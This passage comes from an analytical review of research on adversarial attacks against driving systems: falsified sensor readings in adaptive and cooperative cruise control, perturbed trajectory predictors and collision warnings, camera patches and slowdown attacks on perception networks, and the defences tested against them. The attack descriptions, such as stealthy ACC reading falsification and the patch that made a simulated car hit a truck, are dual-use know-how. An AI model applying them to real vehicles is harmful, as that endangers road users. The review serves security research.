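For rear-end risk, the direction of the error matters more than the average error. The sideways error grew by half, from 0.62 to 0.93 m, but the error along the road grew only from 0.78 to 0.86 m, and reached only 1.01 m even when Wang and Liu allowed changes of up to 30%. The attack mainly worsened the model's predictions of lane changes. Still, the search often chose to alter the speed of the vehicle directly ahead, which any car-following model relies on.

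A smaller version of the model, Llama2-7B, was less accurate without an attack but also lost less under one. Its F1 score fell from 87 to 80, and its position error hardly changed. F1 fell from 90 to 84 for a version of the larger model whose training stopped early, and from 95 to 88 for a version that first wrote out the features it was using. Wang and Liu suggest that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and that larger and more specialised models are more vulnerable. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the larger model lost its advantage under attack but still scored about the same as the smaller one (81 and 80).

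The experiment also gives the attacker some help, because the search keeps a change if it moves the prediction further from the path the car really took. A real attacker would not know that path yet and would need a substitute, such as the distance from the model's undisturbed prediction.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs less feedback, only a yes or no on whether the attack has worked. The method starts with a heavily altered path that already misleads the predictor. It then alternates between a sideways step, which keeps the same distance from the true path, and a step toward the true path, rejecting any step that makes the attack fail. The result is a slightly altered path just inside the region where the predictor fails. In one case the alteration shrank from 9.48 m at the start to 1.20 m after 24 queries to the model and 0.29 m after 2,007.

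The attack was tested on two neural predictors, Trajectron++ and Grip++, using 100 scenarios from each of two sets of driving recordings and up to 1,000 queries per scenario. The aim was to make a vehicle seem to make a different manoeuvre, with a predicted path at least 2 m to the side of the real one or 3 m ahead of or behind it. This succeeded in 41 to 81% of cases, with alterations below 0.45 m. The lowest rate was for a version of Trajectron++ that also received a map of the road. When the aim was only to make the predictions worse, the average error grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

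A shift of 3 m along the road could make a lead vehicle appear to speed up or brake. But that shift is smaller than the average error of about 4 m that the versions without a map already had on one of the datasets. The yes-or-no feedback is also hard to get, because the attacker has to see the predicted path to check whether it has moved by 2 m, and a car in traffic does not display its predictions. Wang and Liu suggest querying another vehicle that runs the same model, or building a substitute.

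### Paths that no car could drive

If a vehicle's position is recorded every 0.1 seconds, moving a single position by 0.2 m implies an acceleration of 40 m/s², several times what a road car can manage. According to *SA-Attack* (2024), the first attacks on trajectory predictors changed positions directly, within a fixed limit regardless of the vehicle's speed. A later method altered the vehicle's acceleration and steering and calculated the positions from them, but its paths gradually drifted away from the original. *SA-Attack* instead rebuilds the whole path to suit the vehicle's speed.

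Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured how effective an attack remains under such limits. They used PGD to attack Trajectron++'s predictions 1.2 seconds ahead, on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. In every version of the attack, the altered path had to stay within 0.9 m of the original.

| What the attacker may alter | Average prediction error | Average acceleration in the altered path |
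|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, freely | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, within realistic bounds | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with the future path also kept close to the original | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The future path is restricted because a prediction is wrong only if the vehicle then does something else. A driver who wants to turn left but swerves to look as if going straight may no longer be able to make the turn, and the prediction "straight on" would then be correct. With all the limits in place, the attack still doubles the error, but it is about 94% weaker than when positions could be changed freely. Published error figures for attacks without such limits therefore probably overstate the danger by a wide margin, at least where a simple acceleration check is used.

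Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a coming collision from the model. At least 70% of their altered paths led to a collision the model did not predict. In the realistic version, the path before the prediction differed from the original by only 5 to 7 cm. Most of the danger therefore came from what the vehicle did after the prediction, and a better predictor might not have helped much, because the vehicle's earlier path looked like an ordinary turn.

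### False readings in adaptive cruise control

Most work on car following itself has used formulas instead of trained networks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) described the attack as a game in which the attacker falsifies sensor readings to push the gap away from its safe value without being detected, and the follower tries to keep the deviation small. In the paper's car-following formula, older speed readings influence the follower's speed less than recent ones, so the effect of a brief falsification fades.

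Ordinary ACC is simple enough for researchers to derive the harmful readings instead of searching for them. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, use a linear formula that fits recordings of ACC cars well. With closing speed defined as in the rest of this text, it is:

acceleration = k₁ · (s − η − τ·v) − k₂ · Δv

Here η is the gap in standing traffic and τ is the desired headway. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a difference from the desired gap and to the closing speed. The attacker multiplies the reported gap by (1 + δ₁) and the reported closing speed by (1 + δ₂).

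To avoid attention, the attacked car should still accelerate more when the gap is larger, and less when it is closing in faster or already driving faster. Traffic engineers call these conditions the rational driving constraints, and *TRACER* (2026) uses them to trigger its recovery from attacks. The formula meets them as long as δ₁ and δ₂ are both above −1.

To do harm, the attacker makes the traffic less string-stable. A line of cars is string-stable if a small disturbance, such as a tap on the brakes, fades as it passes from each car to the one behind. For the attacked formula, the stability condition simplifies to:

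τ²k₁/2 + τk₂(1 + δ₂) > 1 + δ₁

Overstating the gap raises the right side, and understating the closing speed lowers the left side. The attacker in the worked example made both changes, which weakened the follower's own braking. Here they also amplify the disturbance for every car behind.

Wang and colleagues simulated 40 cars on a 1,400 m ring road. Eight used ACC, and the attacker controlled the readings of four of those. Overstating the gap strengthened stop-and-go waves and shortened the gaps between cars, but let more cars through per hour. Understating the closing speed also strengthened the waves but barely changed capacity. When the attack changed the acceleration command instead of the readings, some runs ended in rear-end collisions, and the share of cases with a TTC below 4 seconds rose from zero to as much as 4%.

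The simulated ACC was unstable even without an attack. With the chosen constants (k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.10, τ = 2.5 seconds), the left side of the stability condition is about 0.41, far below the required 1, and the paper acknowledges that its ACC cars are unstable in every scenario. The attacks therefore made existing waves worse, and the simulation does not show how large an error would destabilise a well-tuned controller.

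Wang (2024), in *An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles*, also requires that the attacked car not crash, since a crash would draw attention. This rules out any false reading that makes the car react more strongly than normal to a growing gap or a rising relative speed. The remaining attacks disrupt traffic and waste fuel. In a simulated line of ten cars, Wang attacked the second car for 30 seconds, and the disturbance spread to the cars behind and lasted well beyond the attack. Attacks that broke the requirement made the car stop dead or run into the one ahead.

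Wang's requirement limits how the car reacts but not the size of the false reading. In the harshest of the supposedly stealthy cases, the attacker cuts the reported gap by 90%. The simulated car normally keeps a gap of about 57 m at 21 m/s, so the reading would instantly drop to about 6 m, and any comparison of successive readings would expose it. The mildest case is more believable because it understates the gap by only about 10%, which initially slows the car at only about 0.1 m/s².

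In the worked example, the linear formula with Wang's constants, which come from tests of commercial ACC cars, gives braking of 1.13 m/s² on the true readings and 0.96 m/s² on the false ones. The false readings reduce braking by 15%, compared with 36% for the Intelligent Driver Model, so the same error can affect one model much more than another.

Neither of these analyses covers when a false reading does the most damage. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a driving policy that sets the car's acceleration. The attacker can interfere only a limited number of times, so it has to learn to save its interference for safety-critical moments. The paper limits the attacker because constant interference is unrealistic and would also dominate the policy's training.

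### False messages in a platoon

Cooperative cruise control, which also uses radio messages from other cars, lets cars drive closer together than ordinary ACC does. Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging these messages, but they do not stop an attacker who has compromised a legitimate group member's car. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) considers this kind of attacker. In its simulation, one follower in a platoon of eight cars sends false data, or the messages stop arriving.

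The tests covered three controllers. One keeps a fixed distance using the measured gap and broadcasts from the leader and the car ahead. Another estimates the acceleration of the car ahead when messages fail. The third combines data from every car in the platoon. The controllers differed considerably in resilience, but each was vulnerable to either jamming or false data.

Most of the false values were very large, including speeds of 150 m/s (540 km/h) and braking of 30 m/s², roughly three times what a road car can achieve. Van der Heijden and colleagues chose simple constant values to find an upper bound on the damage. Their false positions were subtler, with an error that grows by 3 to 11 m every second, like the growing gap error in the worked example. But if the broadcast speed stays true, a receiver can compare it with the reported positions and detect the contradiction.

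A more recent simulation still used large errors. Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated nine connected cars with a desired speed of only 10 m/s. They assumed that the attacker controls both the radio messages and the attacked car's own sensors. When the false data placed the three cars ahead of the fifth car 80 m too far away, the fifth car hit the fourth 63 seconds into the simulation. When the false data gave a tenth of their true speeds, the fifth car slowed down, and the car behind it reached the 600 m mark 3.87 seconds late.

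In this design, each car calculates a separate acceleration for each of up to three cars ahead and uses the lowest. A single false report of a nearby or slow vehicle is therefore enough to make it brake. To make it speed up, the attacker has to falsify the data on every car that would limit its acceleration, including the one directly in front. That makes a dangerous attack harder than a disruptive one, provided the car's own sensors still give correct readings.

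## How have collision-risk predictors held up when attacked?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a neural classifier that judges rear-end risk from one follower's headway. Researchers have tested a few related systems: a forward collision warning with fixed rules, a network that estimates crash risk from traffic-flow data, networks that anticipate accidents from dashcam video, and driving planners that score their own candidate paths for collision risk. Most did worse when researchers altered their inputs. The evidence that hardening these systems helps is weaker than some of the papers suggest.

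### A collision warning delayed by half a second

The test closest to rear-end risk is also the oldest. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, attacked a typical warning system in a driving simulator. The system has no neural risk model. A network finds the lead vehicle in the camera image, a Kalman filter merges camera and radar measurements into one estimate of the gap and closing speed, and a fixed rule turns the estimate into a green, yellow or red light. The light is red if the gap is shrinking and is no longer than

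1.2 · Δv + Δv² / (0.8 · g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance the follower closes during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. The second is the distance it closes while braking at 0.4 g.

The attacker knew the filter's parameters but could falsify only the camera's measurements. The lights had to stay unchanged until a chosen moment. Twenty times a second, the attack predicted the coming measurements, calculated the smallest series of changes to them that would produce the desired lights, and applied the first change.

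In one scenario, the follower approached a lead vehicle at 27 m/s while the lead vehicle travelled at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the follower's driver began to brake 14.57 m away, needed 12.76 m, and narrowly avoided a crash. The attack delayed the red light by half a second, so the driver began to brake at 9.58 m and hit the lead vehicle. In the other scenario, false red lights made the follower's driver brake for two seconds on a clear road, and a distracted driver 7 m behind hit the follower. This attack worked with 1.25 seconds of preparation but failed without any.

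To turn every red light in the half second green, the attacker had to shift single readings by up to 18 m or 18 m/s. A shift of 18 m/s makes a car that is closing at 10 m/s seem to pull away at 8 m/s, while the radar readings stay correct. Yellow lights would have been enough, because the simulated driver ignored those too. The gap was about 21.6 m when the delayed red light came on, and at that gap the rule gives yellow for any closing speed below about 9.1 m/s. An error of roughly 1 m/s in the filter's estimate would probably have caused the same delay. The crash also depends on the assumed braking of 0.4 g. A driver who braked at 0.53 g from the same point would have avoided it.

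### Adversarial training

Engineers can try to harden a neural risk model with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. *Deep Learning Serves Traffic Safety Analysis* (2022), a review, describes attacker and defender as players in a two-player game. Adversarial training turns that game into a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |d| ≤ ε of L(f(x + d; θ), y) ]

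Here θ represents the network's adjustable numbers and y is the correct label of the training input x. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change d that raises the error L most. Researchers usually approximate it with PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce the error on the attacked inputs. Training alternates between the two, so a 20-step attack adds about 20 gradient calculations to each update.

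Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data, as the worked example in the previous section shows. The attacker disguised a 36 m gap closing at 3 m/s as a 37.8 m gap closing at 2 m/s. Some followers really are 37.8 m behind a lead vehicle and closing at 2 m/s, and a model that receives only these numbers has to give both followers the same answer. If training teaches it to warn the follower under attack, it will also warn the other, who may not need it. In the invented risk model, the alarm threshold near this point would have to drop from 0.5 to about 0.3, which would cause more false alarms. Adversarially trained image classifiers also usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

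The protection also covers only the changes that the inner search explores. A network trained on gap errors of up to 1.8 m may fail at 5 m, and it has not been trained on a lead vehicle whose driver brakes to mislead it. Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) tested five attacks on three networks that steer from camera images. The simplest attack, a variant of FGSM, had a success rate of only 16.2% on one network, but the other four attacks had high success rates on all three.

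### Crash risk from traffic flow

*Improving Model Robustness of Traffic Crash Risk Evaluation via Adversarial Mix-Up* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a convolutional network that uses traffic-flow data to recognise conditions in which a crash is likely. The network assesses the traffic as a whole and does not model a following vehicle or its gap to the vehicle ahead.

Yu and colleagues created altered inputs by mixing samples recorded before crashes with samples from ordinary traffic. Mix-up normally takes a weighted average of two samples, which can produce traffic that cannot exist. For example, an equal average of 20 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h (a flow of 2,000 vehicles per hour) and 80 vehicles per kilometre at 20 km/h (1,600 vehicles per hour) is 50 vehicles per kilometre, 60 km/h and 1,800 vehicles per hour. But 50 vehicles per kilometre at 60 km/h would be a flow of 3,000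 vehicles per hour. They therefore mixed the samples under the traffic-flow fundamental diagram, the curve that links density, speed and flow on a road. This constraint has the same role as the requirement that a false gap be consistent with a false closing speed.

The altered samples reduced the network's accuracy by 8.0% and its sensitivity, the share of real crash cases it flags, by 18.0%. The drop in sensitivity is more serious because it means the network classified more dangerous traffic as normal. Crashes are rare, so a model can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

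Yu and colleagues then used adversarial training designed to cover the scarce crash samples and the different ways risk builds up. It prevented 76.5% of the loss in accuracy and 98.9% of the loss in sensitivity, leaving drops of about 1.9% and 0.2%. This is the best recovery reported for a crash-risk model, but the model was tested on the same type of altered sample used in training. Those samples also imitate natural fluctuations in traffic. An attacker who searched for the most harmful change within the same limits could probably do more damage, and the published figures do not show how much of it the training would prevent.

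### Accident anticipation from dashcam video

Wang, Wang and Lai (2026), in *SECURE*, started from CRASH, a network that outputs an accident probability for every frame of a dashcam video. CRASH detects road users, converts them and the whole frame into numerical features, and passes these through a recurrent network. They found that small changes to its inputs considerably shifted both its predictions and its internal features.

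*SECURE* defines robustness through four attributes, each of which limits a difference between two outputs or two sets of features:

| What is compared | Accident probability | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| The new model and the original CRASH, on the same clean input | Consistency in prediction space | Consistency in the latent manifold |
| The new model on a clean input and on an altered one | Stability in prediction dynamics | Stability in latent dynamics |

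The consistency attributes keep the new model close to what CRASH had already learned, and the stability attributes make it less sensitive to changes. Wang, Wang and Lai measure each difference as a mean squared error and add all four to CRASH's ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + 50 · (output consistency + output stability) + 0.01 · (feature consistency + feature stability)

The inner search uses 20 PGD steps to find the change of at most 0.01 that most increases the four added terms. The outer step then updates the network on the total loss.

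They used two collections of five-second clips, the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD) and the Car Crash Dataset (CCD). The table shows average precision in percent, which measures how well a model ranks accident clips above other clips across all warning thresholds.

| Test condition | CRASH, DAD | SECURE, DAD | CRASH, CCD | SECURE, CCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 67.2 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
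| Random noise in the input features | 63.4 | 68.3 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Random noise in the weights of one recurrent layer | 44.7 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 81.5 |

The noise in both rows has a standard deviation of 0.2. On CCD, noise in the input features barely changed CRASH's average precision but cut its average warning time from 4.55 to 3.97 seconds. SECURE's warning time fell only from 4.58 to 4.48 seconds. A longer warning time does not always mean better prediction. On DAD, noise in the weights raised CRASH's warning time from 3.02 to 3.12 seconds while its precision collapsed, presumably because the damaged network gave high probabilities too readily.

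Wang, Wang and Lai trained SECURE against gradient attacks but report tests only with random noise, so their results do not show how it performs under attack. The training altered features instead of camera pixels, but someone outside the car can alter only the pixels. Noise in the network's weights is even further from an evasion attack because it changes the model itself.

The reported gain on clean data is surprising because adversarial training usually worsens performance on clean data. Wang, Wang and Lai suggest that real driving data already contain noise that the new training suppresses. That is possible, but the gain on DAD is only 1.5 points, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. Published DAD scores for the same model also vary by more than that. For example, the average precision of UString, an earlier network, is 58.0% in *SECURE* and 53.7% in the main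 comparison in *ROAR* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

### Random noise as a test of robustness

The average precision of *ROAR*, another accident-anticipation network, fell from 95.3% to 92.3% when its designers added very strong random noise to a third dataset, A3D. That dataset has 1,087 accident clips and 114 others, so ranking the clips at random would score about 90.5%. The designers present the model as robust because the drop was small, but the noise removed about 3 of the 4.8 points that separated it from guessing.

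Even a sound noise test would not measure resistance to attack, because random errors largely cancel out while an attacker's add up.

Zeng, Hashim and colleagues (2025), in *Intersection collision prediction and prevention*, also report robustness under random faults. Their model predicts collisions from radio messages between vehicles, and they tested it with random sensor noise and randomly deleted messages. It warned correctly in 91% of collision cases, a higher rate than on the two public datasets they used. They attribute the difference to the small amount of data and its similarity to earlier data. The test does not cover an attacker who can send messages and choose their content. Part of the method section describes a news recommendation system, so the figures deserve little weight.

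*Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025) tested its model on video with half the image covered or with frames removed. Both changes made the model more likely to predict an accident, apparently because real crashes can also interrupt dashcam footage. When the image disappeared at regular intervals, the predicted probability rose and fell in step with the interruptions. Someone who could repeatedly block the camera might therefore cause false alarms without knowing anything about the network.

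### Collision scores inside a driving planner

Some recent driving planners contain learned risk predictors. These planners score a fixed list of candidate paths from the camera images and drive the path with the highest score. In two of them, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, the total score includes learned predictions of collision and TTC. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked these two planners and two others that have no such predictions.

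The attacks assumed full knowledge of the networks and changed each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8/255 of its brightness range. A generic attack used PGD to increase the planner's training error. A targeted attack, with the same number of steps and the same limit, pushed the planned path toward fast forward driving, sideways drift and abrupt braking. The table gives the percentage of recorded scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the planner's fault.

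| Planner | Learned collision and TTC scores | No attack | Generic attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | No | 1.0 | 9.1 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | No | 11.3 | 29.8 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | Yes | 9.5 | 30.7 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | Yes | 7.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

The generic attack left GTRS-Dense's collision rate roughly unchanged, but the targeted attack more than tripled it, so testing with only the generic attack would have missed this weakness. Bouzidi and colleagues credit GTRS-Dense's resilience to its combination of several safety scores. However, GTRS-Aug has similar scores, and under the generic attack it did no better than GTRS-DP, which has none. All the scores depend on the same image features, so one altered image can shift them together.

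The push toward fast forward driving, which matters most for rear-end crashes, caused most of the harm. Removing it from the attack reduced GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 48.7% to 17.7% on a smaller set of scenes. The experiment does not isolate the risk scores, though, because the attack targeted the path and the planner also weighs other scores.

### What carries over to headway classifiers

None of these results gives a failure rate for a classifier that takes one follower's headway as input. The closest vehicle-level model is probably the trajectory predictor that Schumann and colleagues attacked. It missed most of the collisions they constructed, but it predicts a path, and risk is assessed in a later step.

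Researchers usually label the training data with a threshold on headway or TTC, so some weakness is certain even without a test. For example, a rule might call any headway below 1.0 second risky. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 29 m behind the lead vehicle, has a headway of 0.97 seconds, and overstating the gap by 4% makes the situation look safe. At a gap of 20 m, the attacker would have to overstate it by 50%. A network that copied the rule perfectly would be fooled by the same false readings. To measure the weakness added by using a network, an experimenter could attack the network and the rule with the same false readings and count the extra errors the network makes.

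That count would probably be higher for designs with many inputs, such as two seconds of data on the driver, vehicle, road and surroundings, than for a classifier that uses only the gap and two speeds. The drops in Yu and colleagues' traffic-flow model cannot be used to estimate the drops for either design, because that model's inputs describe a whole stream of traffic.

Adversarial training would probably help with the extra errors. It could not help where a false reading matches the accurate reading of a safer situation, unless the model also received an input the attacker had not falsified, such as a second measurement of the gap.

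## Can cameras and radar be made to report a false distance?

Most of the attacks described so far began with a false gap or speed that had already reached the model. An attacker outside the car has to create that reading through a sensor, usually the camera or the radar. Camera attacks have made a cruise control drive into a truck in a simulator and made a network misjudge the gap by tens of metres on recorded video. Radar attacks have produced false distances and speeds on real hardware, in some tests over the air. Those radar tests stopped at the sensor's output and did not include a cruise control that acts on it.

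### Hiding the lead vehicle or moving it

For each image, the network in a camera-based ACC typically outputs a confidence that there is a lead vehicle, along with its distance and speed. An attacker can lower the confidence, so that the system misses the lead vehicle, or raise the distance, so that the system still detects it but places it farther away. Most earlier attacks on vehicle cameras aimed to make the network miss or mislabel an object, and researchers tested them on still images.

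Guo, Dipalma and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, worked out what each change does to a moving car. Their target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company Comma.ai. If the confidence is below 0.5, OpenPilot discards the lead vehicle, and the car speeds up toward the driver's set speed. If the confidence is higher, OpenPilot compares the gap with a safe gap, which version 0.8.3 calculated as

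safe gap = 1.8 · v + 1.8 · Δv + (v² − u²)/(2g) + 4

Here u is the lead vehicle's speed and g is 9.81 m/s². The formula assumes that the follower reacts 1.8 seconds late, brakes as hard as the lead vehicle and stops 4 m behind it. In the earlier example (a car at 30 m/s, 36 m behind a lead vehicle at 27 m/s), the safe gap is 72 m. Guo and colleagues estimate that merging camera and radar data adds a margin of about a quarter of the camera's distance. The camera would therefore have to report more than about 96 m, instead of 36 m, to make this car speed up. A smaller error would presumably still weaken its braking.

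Hiding the lead vehicle has the larger effect while it lasts, because OpenPilot limits acceleration whenever it detects a lead vehicle. A single false image hardly matters in either attack. The car barely moves between images, and a correct image soon undoes the error.

The error is hard to sustain because the gap shrinks as the follower speeds up, and the pattern fills more of the image. The pattern therefore has to work at every distance down to the point of impact. Guo and colleagues optimised a single pattern over simulated images from many distances, in different weather and against different backgrounds, which lowered the confidence and raised the estimated distance at the same time.

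They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car running OpenPilot followed a box truck with the pattern, disguised as an advertisement, on its back. Both drove at about 40 mph (64 km/h) until the truck slowed to a stop. Without the pattern, the car stopped about 4 m behind the truck. With it, the car slowed normally until the gap was 22.5 m, began to speed up 2.5 seconds later, and hit the truck 7.1 seconds after that.

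For about two seconds of that approach, changes in light and background let the network detect the truck again. The car began to slow, but not sharply, because the network still placed the truck much too far away. If the pattern had only hidden the truck, the car would probably have braked properly then.

The attacker in this test knew the whole network, and the paper plots one run with one truck. It shows the camera's estimates but no radar readings, so it is weak evidence about cars that use both sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023) also reports unsafe acceleration that ends in a rear-end collision.

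### Distance errors on recorded video

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the distance error by altering the pixels around the lead vehicle in recorded drives and comparing the output of OpenPilot's network with its output on the original frames. They tried random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adapts its step size) and CAP-Attack. CAP-Attack, introduced in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, carries its pattern over from frame to frame and adjusts it as the lead vehicle moves and grows in the image. It was also tested there against emergency braking and human drivers.

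When the lead vehicle was less than 20 m away, FGSM made it seem 18.3 m farther away on average, CAP-Attack 29.6 m and Auto-PGD 34.5 m. Beyond 20 m, the average errors were between 3.9 and 8.5 m. Chen and colleagues think the attacks work better at close range because a near vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to alter.

The smaller errors can still weaken braking. An error of 8.4 m, the average for Auto-PGD between 20 and 40 m, would make the 36 m gap in the example appear to be 44.4 m. With Yao and Luo's settings and a correct closing speed, the Intelligent Driver Model would then brake at 3.8 m/s² instead of 6.1 m/s².

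Random noise changed the average by no more than 0.3 m at any distance. Positive and negative errors cancel out in these averages, so individual estimates may have had larger errors than the averages.

Chen and colleagues then tested several defences. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values more coarsely. Randomisation randomly resizes the image, pads it or adds noise. They also retrained the network on a mixture of all four kinds of altered frames and used a diffusion model, a generative network that reconstructs a clean image from a damaged one.

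The table gives each defence's average distance error in metres. A positive error means the lead vehicle seems too far away, and a negative one means it seems too close. The last column gives the error when the frames contain only random noise, which is nearly harmless without a defence.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 20–40 m | Auto-PGD, 40–60 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
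|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
| Adversarial training | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Blurring and bit-depth reduction help at long range but leave most of the error at close range, where it is most dangerous. Randomisation corrects most of the error at close range, but even without an attack it makes a vehicle 70 m away seem about 46 m away, which might cause a cruise control to brake.

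The diffusion model has the smallest error at close range but takes one to two seconds per image. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 30 to 60 m in that time. Image processing takes about 20 milliseconds, and adversarial training adds no time once the network is in use.

Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most practical of these defences, but say it reduces accuracy at long range. Their evidence for the reduction is the error of −43 m. Under the three stronger attacks, however, the same network's error at that range was at most 1.5 m, so the −43 m figure may come from a fault in one test.

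A more serious doubt is that Chen and colleagues appear to have calculated the altered frames once, against the original network, and reused them to test the retrained networks. An attacker who recalculated the changes for the retrained network would probably cause larger errors. Training on a single attack was also unreliable. After training on FGSM alone, the network still misjudged the distance to close vehicles by 16.8 m under Auto-PGD.

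They ran a parallel test of stop-sign detection on YOLOv8, a common object detector. They replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, a method for designing stickers that work on real signs. They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal features to different versions of the same image. The table shows mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, in percent.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
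|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Median blurring | 94.6 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.2 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Randomisation | 83.0 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 87.4 |
| Adversarial training on all four | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Contrastive learning on FGSM images | 80.4 | not tested | 98.5 | 93.3 |
| Diffusion model | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 93.7 |

The attacks rank in almost the opposite order for distance estimation and sign detection. Random noise hardly affected the distance estimate but did the most damage to sign detection, while Auto-PGD did the most damage to the distance estimate and the least to sign detection. Median blurring worked well as a defence for signs but poorly for close vehicles. Much of the research on physical attacks uses stop signs, and these figures suggest that its results are a poor guide to how attacks affect distance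 estimates.

### Delaying the answer

An attacker can also make a distance estimate arrive too late. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to Pix2Seq in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*. Pix2Seq is a detector that lists the objects in an image one at a time, much as a language model writes text, and stops when it outputs an end marker. The attack makes small changes to the image that prevent the detector from outputting the marker, so it keeps running.

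The 2023 manuscript describes a CARLA simulation in which an attack slowed Pix2Seq from about 0.1 to about 3.2 seconds per image. At that speed, Pix2Seq could process only about 12 images in a 40-second drive, instead of 400. All 40 car-following drives with the attack ended in a collision, and none without it did.

In the running example, suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² just after the camera takes an image. Over the next 3.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by 9.6 m because the follower was already faster, and by another 25.6 m because of the braking. When the result for that image comes out, it still gives the distance as 36 m, but the actual gap is less than 1 m.

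To compensate for the delay, the simulated controller identified old data by its time stamp and estimated the lead vehicle's current position by assuming it had kept its speed. This estimate is wrong when the lead vehicle brakes. Such controllers also commonly plan only about two seconds ahead, which is less than the delay.

Delay alone does not account for the 40 collisions, because the attack also made some detections wrong. The car relied on this one detector and had no radar to check it against. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the network and somewhere to put the pattern, such as a roadside sticker or the camera of a parked car.

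The weakness is that the network's calculation time depends on what is in the image. A detector with a fixed amount of calculation per image should be harder to slow down, although an earlier attack, *SlowLiDAR*, increased the response time of a lidar detector by more than 3,000%. Limiting how many items Pix2Seq may list would cap the delay, but in heavy traffic it might also leave real vehicles off the list.

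### Planners that never estimate a distance

Some newer systems go directly from camera images to a planned path, so an attacker has no distance to falsify and has to change the choice of path instead. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked planners that score a list of paths and drive the highest-scoring one. The scores of a safe and an unsafe path are often close, so a small change in the image can reverse their order. The planner may then switch at once from a path that keeps its distance to one that runs into the lead vehicle. These planners do not check the chosen path's geometry after scoring it.

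The earlier results came from changing every pixel of the front camera's image, which requires access to the camera feed. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated a patch on nearby vehicles, scaled to cover half of each vehicle's outline. They optimised one pattern for all scenes, which is closer to what somebody could print. The table shows the percentage of recorded scenes that ended in an at-fault collision.

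| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The patch was much weaker than the pixel changes, which had raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate to 38.4%, and it hardly affected GTRS-DP. It still mattered for DiffusionDrive's following distance, raising the share of scenes in which the model's path had an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

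Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that patches mainly cause frontal collisions and do not push cars off the road. This is consistent with placing the patch on the back of a lead vehicle, but they base the conclusion on a single drive. The rates for that drive change in steps of 8.33 points, which suggests that it contained only 12 scenes.

All of these figures come from open-loop tests, in which the car never moves along the bad path and the patch never grows in the image. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a closed-loop alternative, in which researchers place the patch inside the CARLA simulator and let the attacked system drive past it. These patches are designed to stop or steer the car. A closed-loop test of attacks on the estimated gap to a lead vehicle would measure rear-end risk better.

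### How a radar measures distance and speed

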